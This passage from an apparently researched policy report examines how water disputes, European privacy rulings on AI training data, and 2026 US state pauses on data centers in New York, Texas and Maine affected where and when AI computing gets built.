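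In spring 2026, Tucson discovered that a contractor was trucking city water to the site to control dust, and revoked the contractor's water meter. The county then cited the contractor for dust violations, and Beale briefly paused work while it looked for another water supply.

Kunichoff (2026) reports in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply across* that Project Blue's first phase could be complete by the end of 2028. Beale was still aiming to open in 2027 four months after the council's vote, so the vote alone probably does not explain the delay.

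Tucson has since tightened its own rules. New businesses that use about 7.5 million gallons a month or more must submit a conservation plan, and in August 2026 the council adopted a public review process for large data centers. Neither rule would have much affected the redesigned Project Blue, which is outside the city and is projected to use at most about 600,000 gallons a month.

### Texas and the new reporting laws

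On June 10, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told state regulators that he would work with the legislature to require water-efficient technology, "such as closed-loop cooling systems," in all new data centers. Abbott (2026) also pledged to make large data centers report their electricity and water use to the Public Utility Commission every year, but did not say whether the reports would be public. Both proposals are for the 2027 legislative session. In July, the commission and ERCOT recommended a law requiring data centers to register with them so that the state would have accurate information about electricity and water use. The audit that Abbott ordered in August includes questions about each project's projected annual and peak water use, water sources and cooling technology.

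A closed-loop requirement would change little for many of the largest builders. Abilene and most of the other Stargate sites will have closed loops anyway, and Google plans air cooling at three new Texas campuses. The legislature would also have to define "closed loop" carefully. A rule that covered only the loop around the chips would let a site evaporate millions of gallons on a hot day, as the one in Indiana will. Requiring the whole site to be dry would increase its power use on summer afternoons, when the Texas grid is often under strain.

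New Jersey and California have already passed reporting laws:

| State | Status | Information required |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Enacted in 2026 | Energy use, peak daily water use, water sources and backup power, twice a year |
| California | Two bills signed in 2026 | Potential and actual water use |
| Texas | Proposed for 2027 | Annual electricity and water use |

A new New Jersey law requires data centers to report their water and energy use (Nieto-Munoz, 2026, *New NJ law requires data centers to report water and energy use*). Because the reports include peak daily water use, they are more useful to a water utility than annual totals alone. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar bill in 2025 but later signed AB 2619 and AB 2469. *Next steps towards clarity on data center water use* (Kiparsky, 2026) describes the two laws as great progress. None of these laws limits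 how much water a data center may use, but disclosure could still affect projects by prompting local opposition. Tucson residents organized against Project Blue once they learned how much water it would need.

### Whether AI's water use is overstated

National totals are the best evidence that the concern is exaggerated. Han and colleagues, who are worried about data centers' effects on water systems, project that all US data centers will withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons in 2030 if they use water as intensively as in 2024. That would be 0.6 to 1.1 percent of what public water systems withdraw. Irrigation and power plants account for more than 85 percent of all US withdrawals, so data centers would account for less than 0.2 percent of the national total.

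Training a model uses little water by comparison. At the evaporative site's rate, the 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier would consume:

9,300 chips × 2.06 kW × 2,400 hours × 1.13 liters per kWh ≈ 52 million liters

That is 42 acre-feet, or about a tenth of what one Tucson golf course uses in a year. By the same arithmetic, a single chatbot reply of 10¹⁴ operations consumes roughly one drop of water, or several if chip utilization is lower. A run that filled a one-gigawatt site for 100 days would use about as much as three or four golf courses do in a year.

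People who think the problem is real point out that data centers evaporate about three-quarters of the water they withdraw, while other customers of public systems return most of theirs. The projected share of public supply in 2030 rises to between 4 and 7 percent when measured by consumption. These figures also leave out the water used to manufacture chips and generate electricity. Electricity generation usually uses more water than a data center does on site, although most of it is not drinking water.

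Han and colleagues estimate that US data centers will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new peak water capacity between 2024 and 2030. New York City uses about 1,000 million gallons on an average day. If the industry cuts its water use per kilowatt-hour by 10 percent a year, the estimate falls to 227 to 604 million. In the most demanding case, the new capacity could cost up to $58 billion. The industry could afford this, since it is roughly the price of 1.5 gigawatts of AI data centers, but a small town could not.

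National totals show that AI is not about to exhaust the country's water, but they are little help to a county deciding whether to supply one campus. In Indiana, a single data center will take almost a third of a new regional supply. Low water use at a dry-cooled site does not rule out a local shortage, since some developers chose dry cooling because the local utility had no water to sell them.

### What the refusals changed

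In Uruguay, Chile and Tucson, the developer gave up water cooling. Only the Uruguay project also shrank, and water was not the only concern there. In Chile, Google restarted the permit process, which was the closest any of these cases came to stopping a project. Project Blue, the Tucson project, kept its land but changed its water source and stayed under county jurisdiction, a form of displacement without relocation.

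None of these data centers was known to be a frontier training site. Google said the Uruguayan data center would use less than 560 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of about 64 megawatts, a tenth of Fairwater Atlanta's IT power. The Chilean project's $200 million would buy only about 5 megawatts of AI data center at current costs. Project Blue is large enough to train a frontier model, but Beale has not announced who will use it.

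Companies now often design data centers to avoid conflicts over limits on water use. Google chooses air cooling or recycled water where it has assessed a local water source to be at high risk.

The SpaceX campus proposed for Cochise County could be the first large test of water rules at a frontier site. Migoya (2026), in *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center planed*, reports that the $50 billion project faces questions about water and power before a hearing set for December 9. At the two rates in the table above, a 6-gigawatt campus would consume about 3,200 to 26,000 acre-feet a year, so the county cannot judge the project's effect on its groundwater without knowing how SpaceX will cool the campus.

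## 2025 to 2026: European courts and lawmakers reconsider training on personal data

European privacy law kept affecting AI training after the interruptions of 2023 and 2024 because developers cannot easily train a language model without text that mentions people. In May 2025 a German court let Meta train on Europeans' public posts. In October 2026 EU governments backed a change to the GDPR that would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interest for AI training.

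### How Meta resumed

On April 14, 2025, Meta announced that it would begin training on European adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts on May 27, eleven months later than it had first planned. It would also use their conversations with its AI assistant.

Meta notified users in its apps and by email, and they had about six weeks to object before training began. They could also keep posts out of the dataset by making them private. Ireland's Data Protection Commission let the training go ahead with the safeguards Meta had added during the pause, but required the company to report in October on how well they worked (*DPC statement on Meta AI*, 2025).

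The right to object protected account holders better than other people. If an account holder posted about a friend's illness, only the account holder's objection could keep the post out of the dataset. Schools, clubs and companies could not object for their pages.

### Why the Cologne court refused to stop the training

The German consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on May 12 for an urgent injunction against Meta. The court heard the case on May 22 and refused the injunction the next day, in a judgment the association has published. Because the proceedings were urgent, Meta had to show only that its factual claims were more likely true than false, and the court could not refer questions to the European Court of Justice.

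The court applied the three tests for legitimate interest. It accepted that Meta had a real interest in building an assistant adapted to local customs. The association argued that Meta could instead train on anonymized or synthetic data, or only on users' conversations with the assistant. The court found no reliable alternative that would work as well, and it refused to set conditions that no developer could meet.

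Weighing Meta's interest against users' rights was harder. The court held that users could expect Meta to train on anything they posted from June 26, 2024, the start date in Meta's original announcement, but conceded that they could not have expected this for older posts. It still found that Meta's interest prevailed, mainly because users could object or make those posts private. It also considered that the posts were already public and that the AI Act aims to make the EU a world leader in trustworthy AI.

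Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who spoke at the hearing, agreed that users could not have expected Meta to train on their older posts. According to press reports cited in Taylor Wessing's *meta vs verbraucherzentrale nrw* (2025), the commissioner had begun proceedings to keep Meta from training on Germans' data for at least another three months. Meta nevertheless started training on May 27, according to the commissioner's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025).

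### Sensitive data, the weakest part of the ruling

The GDPR generally prohibits the use of data that reveals someone's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, among other things. A company's legitimate interest in using the data does not lift this prohibition. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the European Court of Justice held that if a company collects a dataset as a whole and cannot separate out the sensitive items, a single sensitive item can make the use of the entire dataset unlawful.

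The Cologne court accepted that Meta's training data would contain sensitive information. The ban on processing such information has an exception for what people have clearly made public about themselves, but this does not cover a post about a friend's illness. For such posts, the court relied on a 2019 ruling on search engines, under which the ban takes effect only after the person concerned asks for removal. It applied the same rule to Meta, at least where the company was not deliberately seeking sensitive data.

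The comparison is strained because a search engine can drop a link quickly, while a developer cannot cleanly remove a fact from a trained model. The court recognized this problem. Meta had told the court that it would leave such data out of future training so that the information would gradually fade from its models.

The court also argued that a literal reading would make it impossible to train generative AI on large datasets in the EU, and that lawmakers could not have intended this. That inference is reasonable, but the European Court of Justice could still prefer the literal reading. The Cologne judges said that full proceedings might require a referral to that court. The urgent decision is final, but the parties can still bring full proceedings, according to heise's *Urgent decision*.

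Lawyers disagree about the ruling. The law firm Freshfields (2025) found it convincing. The legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch examined it together with a later judgment from Schleswig, and FAU's *Blogged* (2025) reports that the cases raise serious worries about how courts are applying EU law to AI.

### The inquiry into Grok

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry on April 11, 2025, into whether X had lawfully let xAI train Grok on Europeans' public posts. The 2024 court case had ended with X deleting some of the posts, but the court did not rule on whether their use was legal. The inquiry is meant to decide that, and whether X told users enough.

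By early December 2026, almost 20 months later, the regulator had announced no decision or fine. (An inquiry it opened in February 2026 concerns sexualized images that people made with Grok, not the model's training.) Even a large fine might have little immediate effect, because an Irish court must confirm each fine before the company has to pay it. The regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but has collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

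Informal pressure has worked much faster. In November 2026 the Irish regulator asked X to stop training on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X confirmed it had suspended this use, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*.

On December 4 the Data Protection Commission announced that several global technology companies had committed not to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read, such as a user's email. The companies, which the *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) does not name, had planned to do so. An agent with access to one person's inbox can also read what other people have written to that person, usually without the senders' knowledge. The commission considers training on private communications a breach of the GDPR.

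These commitments may matter more than a fine on X would, because they apply before the companies have trained their models on the data. Outsiders can check little about the commitments because the regulator has not published them. It also did not say whether they cover people outside Europe.

### What Article 88c would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that it expects to save businesses €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). One part would add an Article 88c to the GDPR, confirming that developing or operating an AI system can count as a legitimate interest. Another part, in force since July 2026, amended the AI Act but did not change the GDPR's rules on legitimate interest.

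*Digital Omnibus Package* (Kaufmann and Eisenmenger, 2026) explains that Article 88c would settle only whether a developer has an interest the law recognizes. Developers seldom fail that test anyway, and they would still have to show that the processing is necessary and that people's rights do not outweigh their interest. The article would therefore change less than its supporters and critics sometimes suggest.

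The Commission attached several safeguards. Developers would have to limit personal data when choosing sources and when training and testing a model, keep the model from disclosing personal data it had retained, and tell people more about how they use the data. Anyone could object to the use of their data without giving a reason, and the company could no longer refuse by citing compelling grounds.

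A companion proposal on sensitive data could have a greater effect. A developer would have to try to keep such data out of its datasets and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, which could include rebuilding the model, the developer could keep the data but would have to prevent the model from revealing it. This would give developers a much firmer legal basis than the Cologne court's comparison with search engines. Regulators would also find it harder to order a frontier model deleted because of sensitive data left in it, since the developer could cite the effort retraining would require.

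### The arguments over the proposal

Companies mainly want to know, before they train a model, that regulators will accept their legal basis for using personal data. Kaufmann and Eisenmenger, who advise businesses, welcome the clarification but warn that an unconditional right to object would be hard to honor. Once AI agents are as common at work as email, an employer could not realistically keep one employee's data out of all of them.

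The research center CERRE also supports the basic idea, concluding in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) that Article 88c would remove legal uncertainty that has held back European AI development. But it criticizes the drafting because the proposal does not define the "operation" of AI and would let member states bring back consent requirements. CERRE also warns that parts of the package could strengthen the companies that already dominate the market, because large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project, though CERRE states that its authors worked independently.

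The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion on the package. Their objections helped defeat a separate proposal to change the definition of personal data. Under that proposal, information would have counted as personal only if the company holding it could identify the person. A developer that received medical records with codes in place of names might then have needed no legal ground for training on them. This could have weakened privacy law's limits on training far more than Article 88c would. CERRE agrees that lawmakers should not change such a basic concept to promote innovation.

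EU governments kept the existing definition when they agreed on their position on October 21, 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They also rewrote Article 88c and renumbered it Article 88bis. The privacy group noyb objects in *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) that the new text only repeats rights and duties already in the GDPR and requires no real safeguards of its own.

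| | GDPR today | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Governments' position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI training | Possible, case by case | Expressly recognized | Expressly recognized |
| Right to object | Person must cite their own situation | Unconditional | As today |
| Definition of personal data | Broad | Narrower, depending on who holds the data | As today, with new rules on replacing names with codes |

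noyb also argues that companies could use almost any data "in the context of AI" because the law would presume that their interests prevail. That probably goes too far. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes the new article as relying on the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interest, which includes the tests of necessity and balance. noyb is on firmer ground about the safeguards. If its reading of the text is correct, the governments have removed the unconditional right to object, which was the main thing the Commission had offered people in return.

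The proposal is not yet law. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 and then negotiate with EU governments and the Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that the groups in Parliament still disagreed widely in early October. Until the new text passes, developers in Europe have to rely on the current GDPR and rulings like the one in Cologne.

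### How the GDPR changed firms' computing

The best evidence on privacy law and computing comes from ordinary businesses. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), the economists Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng used seven years of records from a large cloud provider to compare European customers with similar American ones before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the gap that opened afterward measures the effect of the law.

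European firms stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing than the comparison implied. The economists estimate that the GDPR had the same effect on firms as a 20 percent rise in the cost of data. They also found that data and computing are strong complements, so a firm with less data has less use for processing power.

Data and computing are similarly linked in a training run, since the number of operations scales roughly with the model's size times the amount of text. If a developer lost 26 percent of its text and changed nothing else, a run of 10²⁶ operations would shrink to 7.4 × 10²⁵. But a frontier developer would probably use the freed chips to train a larger model, repeat some of the text, or replace the missing text with data from elsewhere, as Meta did when it kept training without European posts.

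The 20 percent estimate also suggests a small effect on frontier training. If data accounted for a tenth of the cost of a run, a 20 percent rise in data costs would add only 2 percent to the total. A complete ban on some kind of data would be different, because developers could not get that data at any price.

The study is weak evidence about where frontier training takes place. It predates the generative AI boom, and most of the firms in it were storing business records, not training language models. It also compares European firms with American ones, so it shows that the European firms computed less but not that their work moved to another continent.

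A study of more than 27,000 websites supports CERRE's concern about competition. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that the websites' use of outside technology services, such as advertising and analytics tools, fell by 15 percent for European visitors in the week after the GDPR took effect. Websites tended to keep the largest suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17 percent. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category regulators examined most closely. By analogy, strict rules on training data could favor companies like Meta and Google that already hold their own users' posts and can afford large legal teams.

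### Whether privacy law decides where training happens

The GDPR gives a company little reason to move AI training out of Europe, because the law applies regardless of where the servers are. Mistral, the leading French developer, would still have to comply if it trained every model in Texas.

Courts can also base jurisdiction on where the people in the training data live. The Cologne court did so in Meta's case, although Meta had no branch in Germany, as IPRspr's *KI-Trainingsdatensatz* (2025) summarizes. The location of Meta's training clusters did not affect that conclusion.

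Ireland's experience suggests that the GDPR does not strongly discourage companies from placing servers in Europe. Ireland enforces the GDPR against most of the big American technology companies, yet they kept expanding their data centers there after the law took effect in 2018, until a shortage of electricity led regulators to restrict new grid connections. The comparison with AI training is imperfect because most of these data centers serve cloud customers and do not train frontier models.

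The GDPR does depend on location in one respect, because it restricts sending personal data out of the EU. In 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million and ordered it to stop transferring Europeans' data to China. By June 2026 the regulator was reconsidering the transfer ban after a court ruling (The Irish Times, *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*, 2026). Restrictions on transfers would encourage a company to process European data in Europe, which is the opposite of what the usual argument predicts.

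Privacy law has had a much clearer effect on when products reach Europeans. Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023, according to Kroet (2025), but announced the European rollout about 18 months later, in March 2025. In 2024 it also withheld some of its AI models from the EU, RTÉ reports. Privacy regulators were not the only reason for these delays, since Meta also had to consider other EU laws on large platforms. Withholding a product is also much easier than moving a data center, because a company can block a country's users within a day and keep training its next model in Ohio or Texas.

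The GDPR could have more influence on where AI companies are based. A French developer such as Mistral must comply as soon as it starts collecting text. Under the Italian regulator's reasoning in the ChatGPT case, an American developer with no European office or customers can finish training before the GDPR applies to it. If the European Court of Justice rejected the Cologne court's reading of the rule on sensitive data, Mistral could face legal trouble while still gathering data, but an American start-up could postpone the same problem until it wanted to sell in Europe.

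## 2026: state and local pauses on data centers

Several US governments tried to pause data centers in 2026. Maine's governor vetoed a pause, New York's governor imposed one by executive order, and the governor of Texas told the state's main grid operator to audit data centers before approving more of them. Such a pause applies only within one state, county or power grid, while the GDPR applies regardless of where a company keeps its servers.

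### What each kind of pause can halt

A government can pause a project only by withholding an approval it controls, so the legal form of a pause largely determines which projects it affects.

| Form | What it can halt | What it usually cannot halt |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning moratorium | New land-use approvals in one county or town | Projects that already have approval; sites across the boundary |
| Ballot measure | A rezoning or local policy that voters may overturn | Individual permits; sites elsewhere |
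| State statute | State permits, and local ones if the legislature chooses | Projects that lawmakers exempt, often those under construction |
| Governor's executive order | Permits that state agencies have discretion to refuse | Local approvals; permits an agency must issue by law |
| Instruction to a grid operator | Connections to that grid | Construction; sites that use another grid or only their own power |

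Ballot measures depend most on local rules. Some states let residents petition for a public vote on a new zoning ordinance, and others do not. Courts also commonly let voters reverse a policy but not its application to one building. A campaign that starts after the permits are issued may therefore be too late.

Most of the restrictions in force by July 2026 were local. Larimer County, Colorado, for example, had a temporary moratorium (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). In May, commissioners in Hill County, Texas, voted 3–2 to pause new data center construction for a year. This appears to be the first moratorium by a Texas county (Texas Tribune, 2026). It covers only unincorporated land, so a developer could still build inside a town.

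Texas counties have much weaker land-use powers than cities, so a county moratorium there is easier to challenge. In another county, a proposed six-month pause failed after commissioners learned of a request that the attorney general investigate any county attempting a pause. Commissioner Dave Eagle called the request "a threat letter to us," according to The Texas Tribune.

### Maine's veto

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium. The bill would have stopped new data centers above 20 megawatts for 18 months while a council studied their effects on the grid, electricity prices and the environment. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026 because lawmakers had refused to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay. Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban* quotes her as saying the project had "strong local support from its host community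 and region."

Supporters of the bill could not override the veto. Data Center Watch reports that Maine did end its tax incentives for data centers and set up an advisory council. The moratorium failed because of a disagreement over one project, so a narrow exemption might have allowed it to become law.

### New York's order and the bill behind it

On June 4, 2026, New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. On July 14 she issued Executive Order 62 instead, which made New York the first state with a statewide moratorium. (Some news reports wrongly said that she had signed the bill.)

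The order pauses discretionary permits from the state's Department of Environmental Conservation for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. These permits can cover air pollution, water withdrawals and work in wetlands. The pause lasts until another agency finishes a generic environmental impact statement, which covers the effects of the whole industry instead of one project. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline (Foley & Lardner, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). A developer therefore cannot count on getting a permit in July 2027.

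The order does not cover local permits, projects whose state applications were complete before it took effect, or facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* lists the university consortium Empire AI among the exempt projects. The listed examples make it hard for a company to win an exemption by arguing that training a new model is research.

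The bill is stricter than the order in several ways:

| | Executive Order 62 | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size of data center | 50 MW or more | 20 MW or more |
| Length | Until the study is complete | One year |
| Main exemptions | Complete applications; manufacturing, medical care, education, research | Projects already under construction, among others |
| Longer-term rules | Agencies will study and propose them | New electricity and water rates; renewable energy and efficiency targets |

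The lower threshold would probably add little to the capacity on hold. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* counts 28 large data centers seeking 9,682 megawatts from the state's grid, an average of about 346 megawatts each, which is far above either threshold. The bill's rules on rates and renewable energy would matter more because they would outlast the moratorium.

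On December 2, the bill was still on its way to Governor Hochul (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). Many upstate residents and environmental groups want her to sign it. The law firm Hodgson Russ thinks she will probably veto it by the end of the year, since she chose to issue the order instead (*Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*).

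Hochul also wants to repeal the state's sales tax exemptions for data centers, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). Using the costs given earlier, servers and networking for one gigawatt of IT power cost about $26 billion. New York's 4 percent sales tax would add about $1 billion, and local sales taxes could roughly double that tax. Unlike a one-year pause, the tax would also apply to later chip purchases.

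### The Texas halt

Texas was the more serious test because far more companies want to build there. A Texas Tribune analysis in June 2026 counted 335 existing data centers in the state and more than 248 in development. Only Texas and Virginia had more than 100 active projects (Texas Tribune, 2026).

On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT to audit every data center in ERCOT's interconnection process before letting any more advance. Abbott (2026) noted that ERCOT had requests to connect about 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record peak demand, and that about 90 percent came from data centers. Regulators must deny connection to any project that doesn't comply with the audit.

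Abbott ordered them to obtain several kinds of information from each project:

- who owns and controls it;
- its expected annual and peak electricity use, and any power it will generate itself;
- its water use and cooling;
- the tax breaks and other public money it has received or expects;
- its plans to limit noise, light, traffic and other effects on neighbors.

The commission had already sought some of this information, mostly without success. Only 28 companies replied to its April survey of data center operators about water and power, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. The audit gave companies a much stronger reason to answer, since those that ignore the eligibility checks lose their place in Batch Zero, ERCOT's first joint study of large connection requests.

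Abbott's letter covers data centers of any size, but ERCOT applied the halt only to data centers and crypto mines of 75 megawatts or more. It stopped giving them approval to energize, the final step before they draw power from the grid. Smaller sites can still connect, although those of 25 megawatts or more must answer questions about their effects on the community. In April, 157 data centers and crypto mines between 25 and 75 megawatts were waiting to connect to ERCOT's grid, with a combined demand of about 8,766 megawatts.

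The halt most immediately affected 17 data centers and crypto mines that needed only this last approval and were due to connect by the end of 2026. ERCOT (2026) puts their combined peak demand at 6,608 megawatts, which they would take five years to reach. In August, the law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *Texas Governor Orders Data Center Moratorium* (2026) that the order would disrupt projects under construction and contracts that companies had already signed.

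A developer may be able to avoid the halt without leaving Texas. About 50 of the state's 254 counties are outside ERCOT's region, including El Paso and parts of the Panhandle. Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* notes that the halt may not apply there, or to a site that generates all its own power and never connects to ERCOT. The halt therefore gives developers another reason to install gas turbines on site.

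### What the audit checks

ERCOT split the work into two reports. For the eligibility report, it is checking whether about 300 projects in Batch Zero are real. A developer must show that it controls the land and has posted financial security of $50,000 per megawatt. Depending on how far along a project is, ERCOT may also check equipment orders and construction contracts, or inspect the site. Developers get a chance to explain any inconsistency.

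The security for a one-gigawatt campus is $50 million, about 0.1 percent of the construction cost. That is trivial for a company that intends to build but expensive for a speculator hoping to resell a place in the queue. Under draft rules in August, a developer that withdrew would lose 80 percent of the security left after covering the utility's costs.

Many requests seem to need this scrutiny. Developers must submit computer models of how their sites would behave on the grid. ERCOT had reviewed 290 of these models and found only about 18 percent acceptable on the first attempt. Some of the rest may have had minor errors, since developers get 24 days to fix the problems.

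The community report covers the other matters Abbott raised. ERCOT published its survey questions on September 18 (Weber, 2026, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*). A confidential version will name the projects that did not respond.

The audit was still unfinished in early December. ERCOT is due to file both reports on December 10, a week before the commission meets on December 17. If the commission lifts the halt that day, the halt will have lasted about four and a half months.

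The delay to projects connecting in 2027 may be much shorter. ERCOT had already planned a similar eligibility check and moved it forward at Abbott's request. It also asked the commission to let 23 projects, totaling about 8,800 megawatts, enter the stability studies required for connection before their eligibility was final. Without that permission, the projects would have missed their planned dates in the first half of 2027. The commission has allowed ERCOT to keep processing large projects during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In August the deadline for Batch Zero's results was still April 9, 2027, although Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* cautioned that it might change.

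Several data center companies publicly committed to complying with the audit. Cobler (2026), in *Data center audit lacks specifics*, reported that policy watchers questioned how much the audit would limit the industry's growth. The leading AI developers may even benefit, because they can easily prove that they have land, equipment and money. If the audit removes hundreds of speculative requests, the remaining projects will face less competition for grid capacity.

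### The November election in Texas

In July, Democratic candidate Gina Hinojosa called on Abbott to issue an emergency moratorium on data centers until the legislature met. Her campaign's *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) argued that companies were using up water and electricity while Texans had no say. In her campaign's *Hinojosa on Abbott’s Data Center Political Theater* (2026), she dismissed Abbott's August pause as too weak because it "could be for one day."

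Hinojosa defeated Abbott on November 3. *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (Foxhall, 2026) reports that she still wanted a moratorium until the legislature could pass stronger protections. The legislature convenes on January 12, 2027, and a new governor normally takes office about a week later. Abbott will therefore still be governor when ERCOT reports, and the halt could end before Hinojosa can extend it. Once in office, she could ask regulators for another pause while lawmakers write permanent rules.

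In a June survey by the University of Texas at Austin and the Texas Politics Project, 56 percent of respondents opposed building data centers in their communities, including 42 percent who strongly opposed it. Among rural respondents, 62 percent were opposed. The governor's race is weaker evidence of public opinion on data centers because they were one issue among many, and its result does not show that most Texans want a moratorium.

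Data Center Watch reports that candidates in several states publicly attributed election losses to their support for data center projects. Their explanation is hard to verify, but it could make other officials more cautious about approving projects.

### Why counts of pauses and blocked projects differ

Citing a list by the National Conference of State Legislatures, Data Center Watch reported in July that 14 state legislatures had introduced bills to restrict new data centers. That count includes legislatures whose bills never passed. It also omits the year's two largest actions, Hochul's executive order and Abbott's letter, because neither was a bill. Local moratoriums should be counted separately from both, though a simple total would give a pause in a rural county with one proposed data center the same weight as a pause in a county with twenty.

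Data Center Watch also tracks projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed, but its latest totals are in a report it sells. Any such total depends on when the tracker records each project's status. Project Blue would have looked blocked when Tucson's council ended negotiations in August 2025, but four months later it was going ahead with air cooling. Leaving it listed as blocked would overstate what the opposition achieved, while removing it would omit the water saved by the council's vote.

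Estimates of how much capacity the Texas halt affected vary by a factor of more than 70:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 474 GW | All large requests to ERCOT in June 2026, about a tenth of them not for data centers |
| About 205 GW | Projects submitted for Batch Zero |
| 49.8 GW | Data center demand the audit could delay, as estimated by the research firm BNEF |
| 6.6 GW | Projects awaiting only final approval, at their full size five years after connecting |

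The second figure comes from the law firm Bracewell (2026). *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) includes the BNEF estimate and gives a cost of up to $15 billion. Spread over 49.8 gigawatts, that is about $300 million per gigawatt, or roughly 1 percent of the cost of building an AI data center.

ERCOT's 6.6 gigawatts is the most useful figure for estimating the effect on computing in 2026, though it is too high because those sites will grow in stages. The 474-gigawatt total mainly reflects how many companies had applied, and it would have shrunk even without an audit.

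New York's figures differ for similar reasons. The governor's order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of requests as of May 2026, more than 8 of which arrived in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The Senate's figure of 9.7 gigawatts covers only data centers, while Data Center Watch describes the order's total as including other heavy users of electricity.

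### What happened to frontier AI sites

Of the five largest AI sites in late 2026, only Abilene is in a state with one of these pauses. The site was running before August, partly on power from its own gas plant, so the Texas halt did not shut any of it down. An expansion that needed more power from ERCOT would have required a new approval.

| Site | Expected effect of the pauses |
|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Existing operations continue; new grid connections of 75 MW or more must wait |
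| Meta, El Paso, Texas | Probably none, because El Paso is outside ERCOT |
| Carlyle at Fort Bliss, Texas | Probably none, because the base is also in the El Paso area |
| $19.4 billion project in Genesee County, New York | On hold if it still needs discretionary state permits |

Meta's El Paso data center was under construction ten days after Abbott's order. If the Genesee County budget includes servers, the project would have roughly 500 megawatts of IT power, not far below Fairwater Atlanta. Hochul's order would affect any project still waiting for such permits, a member of her staff told reporters when asked about the Genesee County project. Nothing indicates that a leading AI developer planned to train models there.

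The 17 projects waiting in Texas are more likely to include a frontier cluster, but ERCOT did not name them. If a developer had already installed chips for one gigawatt of IT power at one of these sites, leaving them idle from August 3 to December 17 would cost about $1.9 billion in depreciation:

$26 billion ÷ (5 × 365 days) × 136 days ≈ $1.9 billion

A site planned to match the record for computing capacity would also open with only about 64 percent of that capacity. The developer could reduce the shortfall by sending servers to another campus or running some of them on temporary generators.

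The size thresholds also allow training at smaller sites. A site just under New York's 50-megawatt threshold could repeat a recent frontier training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 56 days.

No frontier cluster is known to have moved to another state or country because of the 2026 pauses. Some may move later, and companies rarely announce why they rejected a location. The Texas halt gave them little reason to leave, because it was due to last only months and exempted sites with their own power. New York would be easier to avoid, because none of the five leading sites is there and other states are still approving projects.

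The local decision that matters most for frontier training is probably the one pending in Cochise County, Arizona, where SpaceX wants up to half as much power as all the requests cited in New York's order combined.

### How soon a pause takes effect

A pause on grid connections affects computing almost immediately, because the sites waiting for approval may already have buildings and chips. A pause on permits takes much longer to have an effect. By Epoch AI's dates, the next expansion at New Carlisle, Indiana, starts operating 22 months after its air permit application.

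On the same schedule, a New York project that was about to apply in July 2026 would have opened around May 2028. A one-year pause would delay it until May 2029. In the meantime, the state's data center capacity could keep growing as projects with complete applications or existing permits opened. A zoning moratorium could take even longer to affect capacity because developers often need zoning approval before they can start the remaining steps.

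Governments can also end a pause before it affects the supply of computing. If New York finishes its study in 2027 and resumes issuing permits, developers may recover some of the lost year by building faster or preparing the site while they wait. Chips bought later would also be more efficient, so a delayed data center could open with more computing capacity than originally planned.

### Why people wanted the pauses

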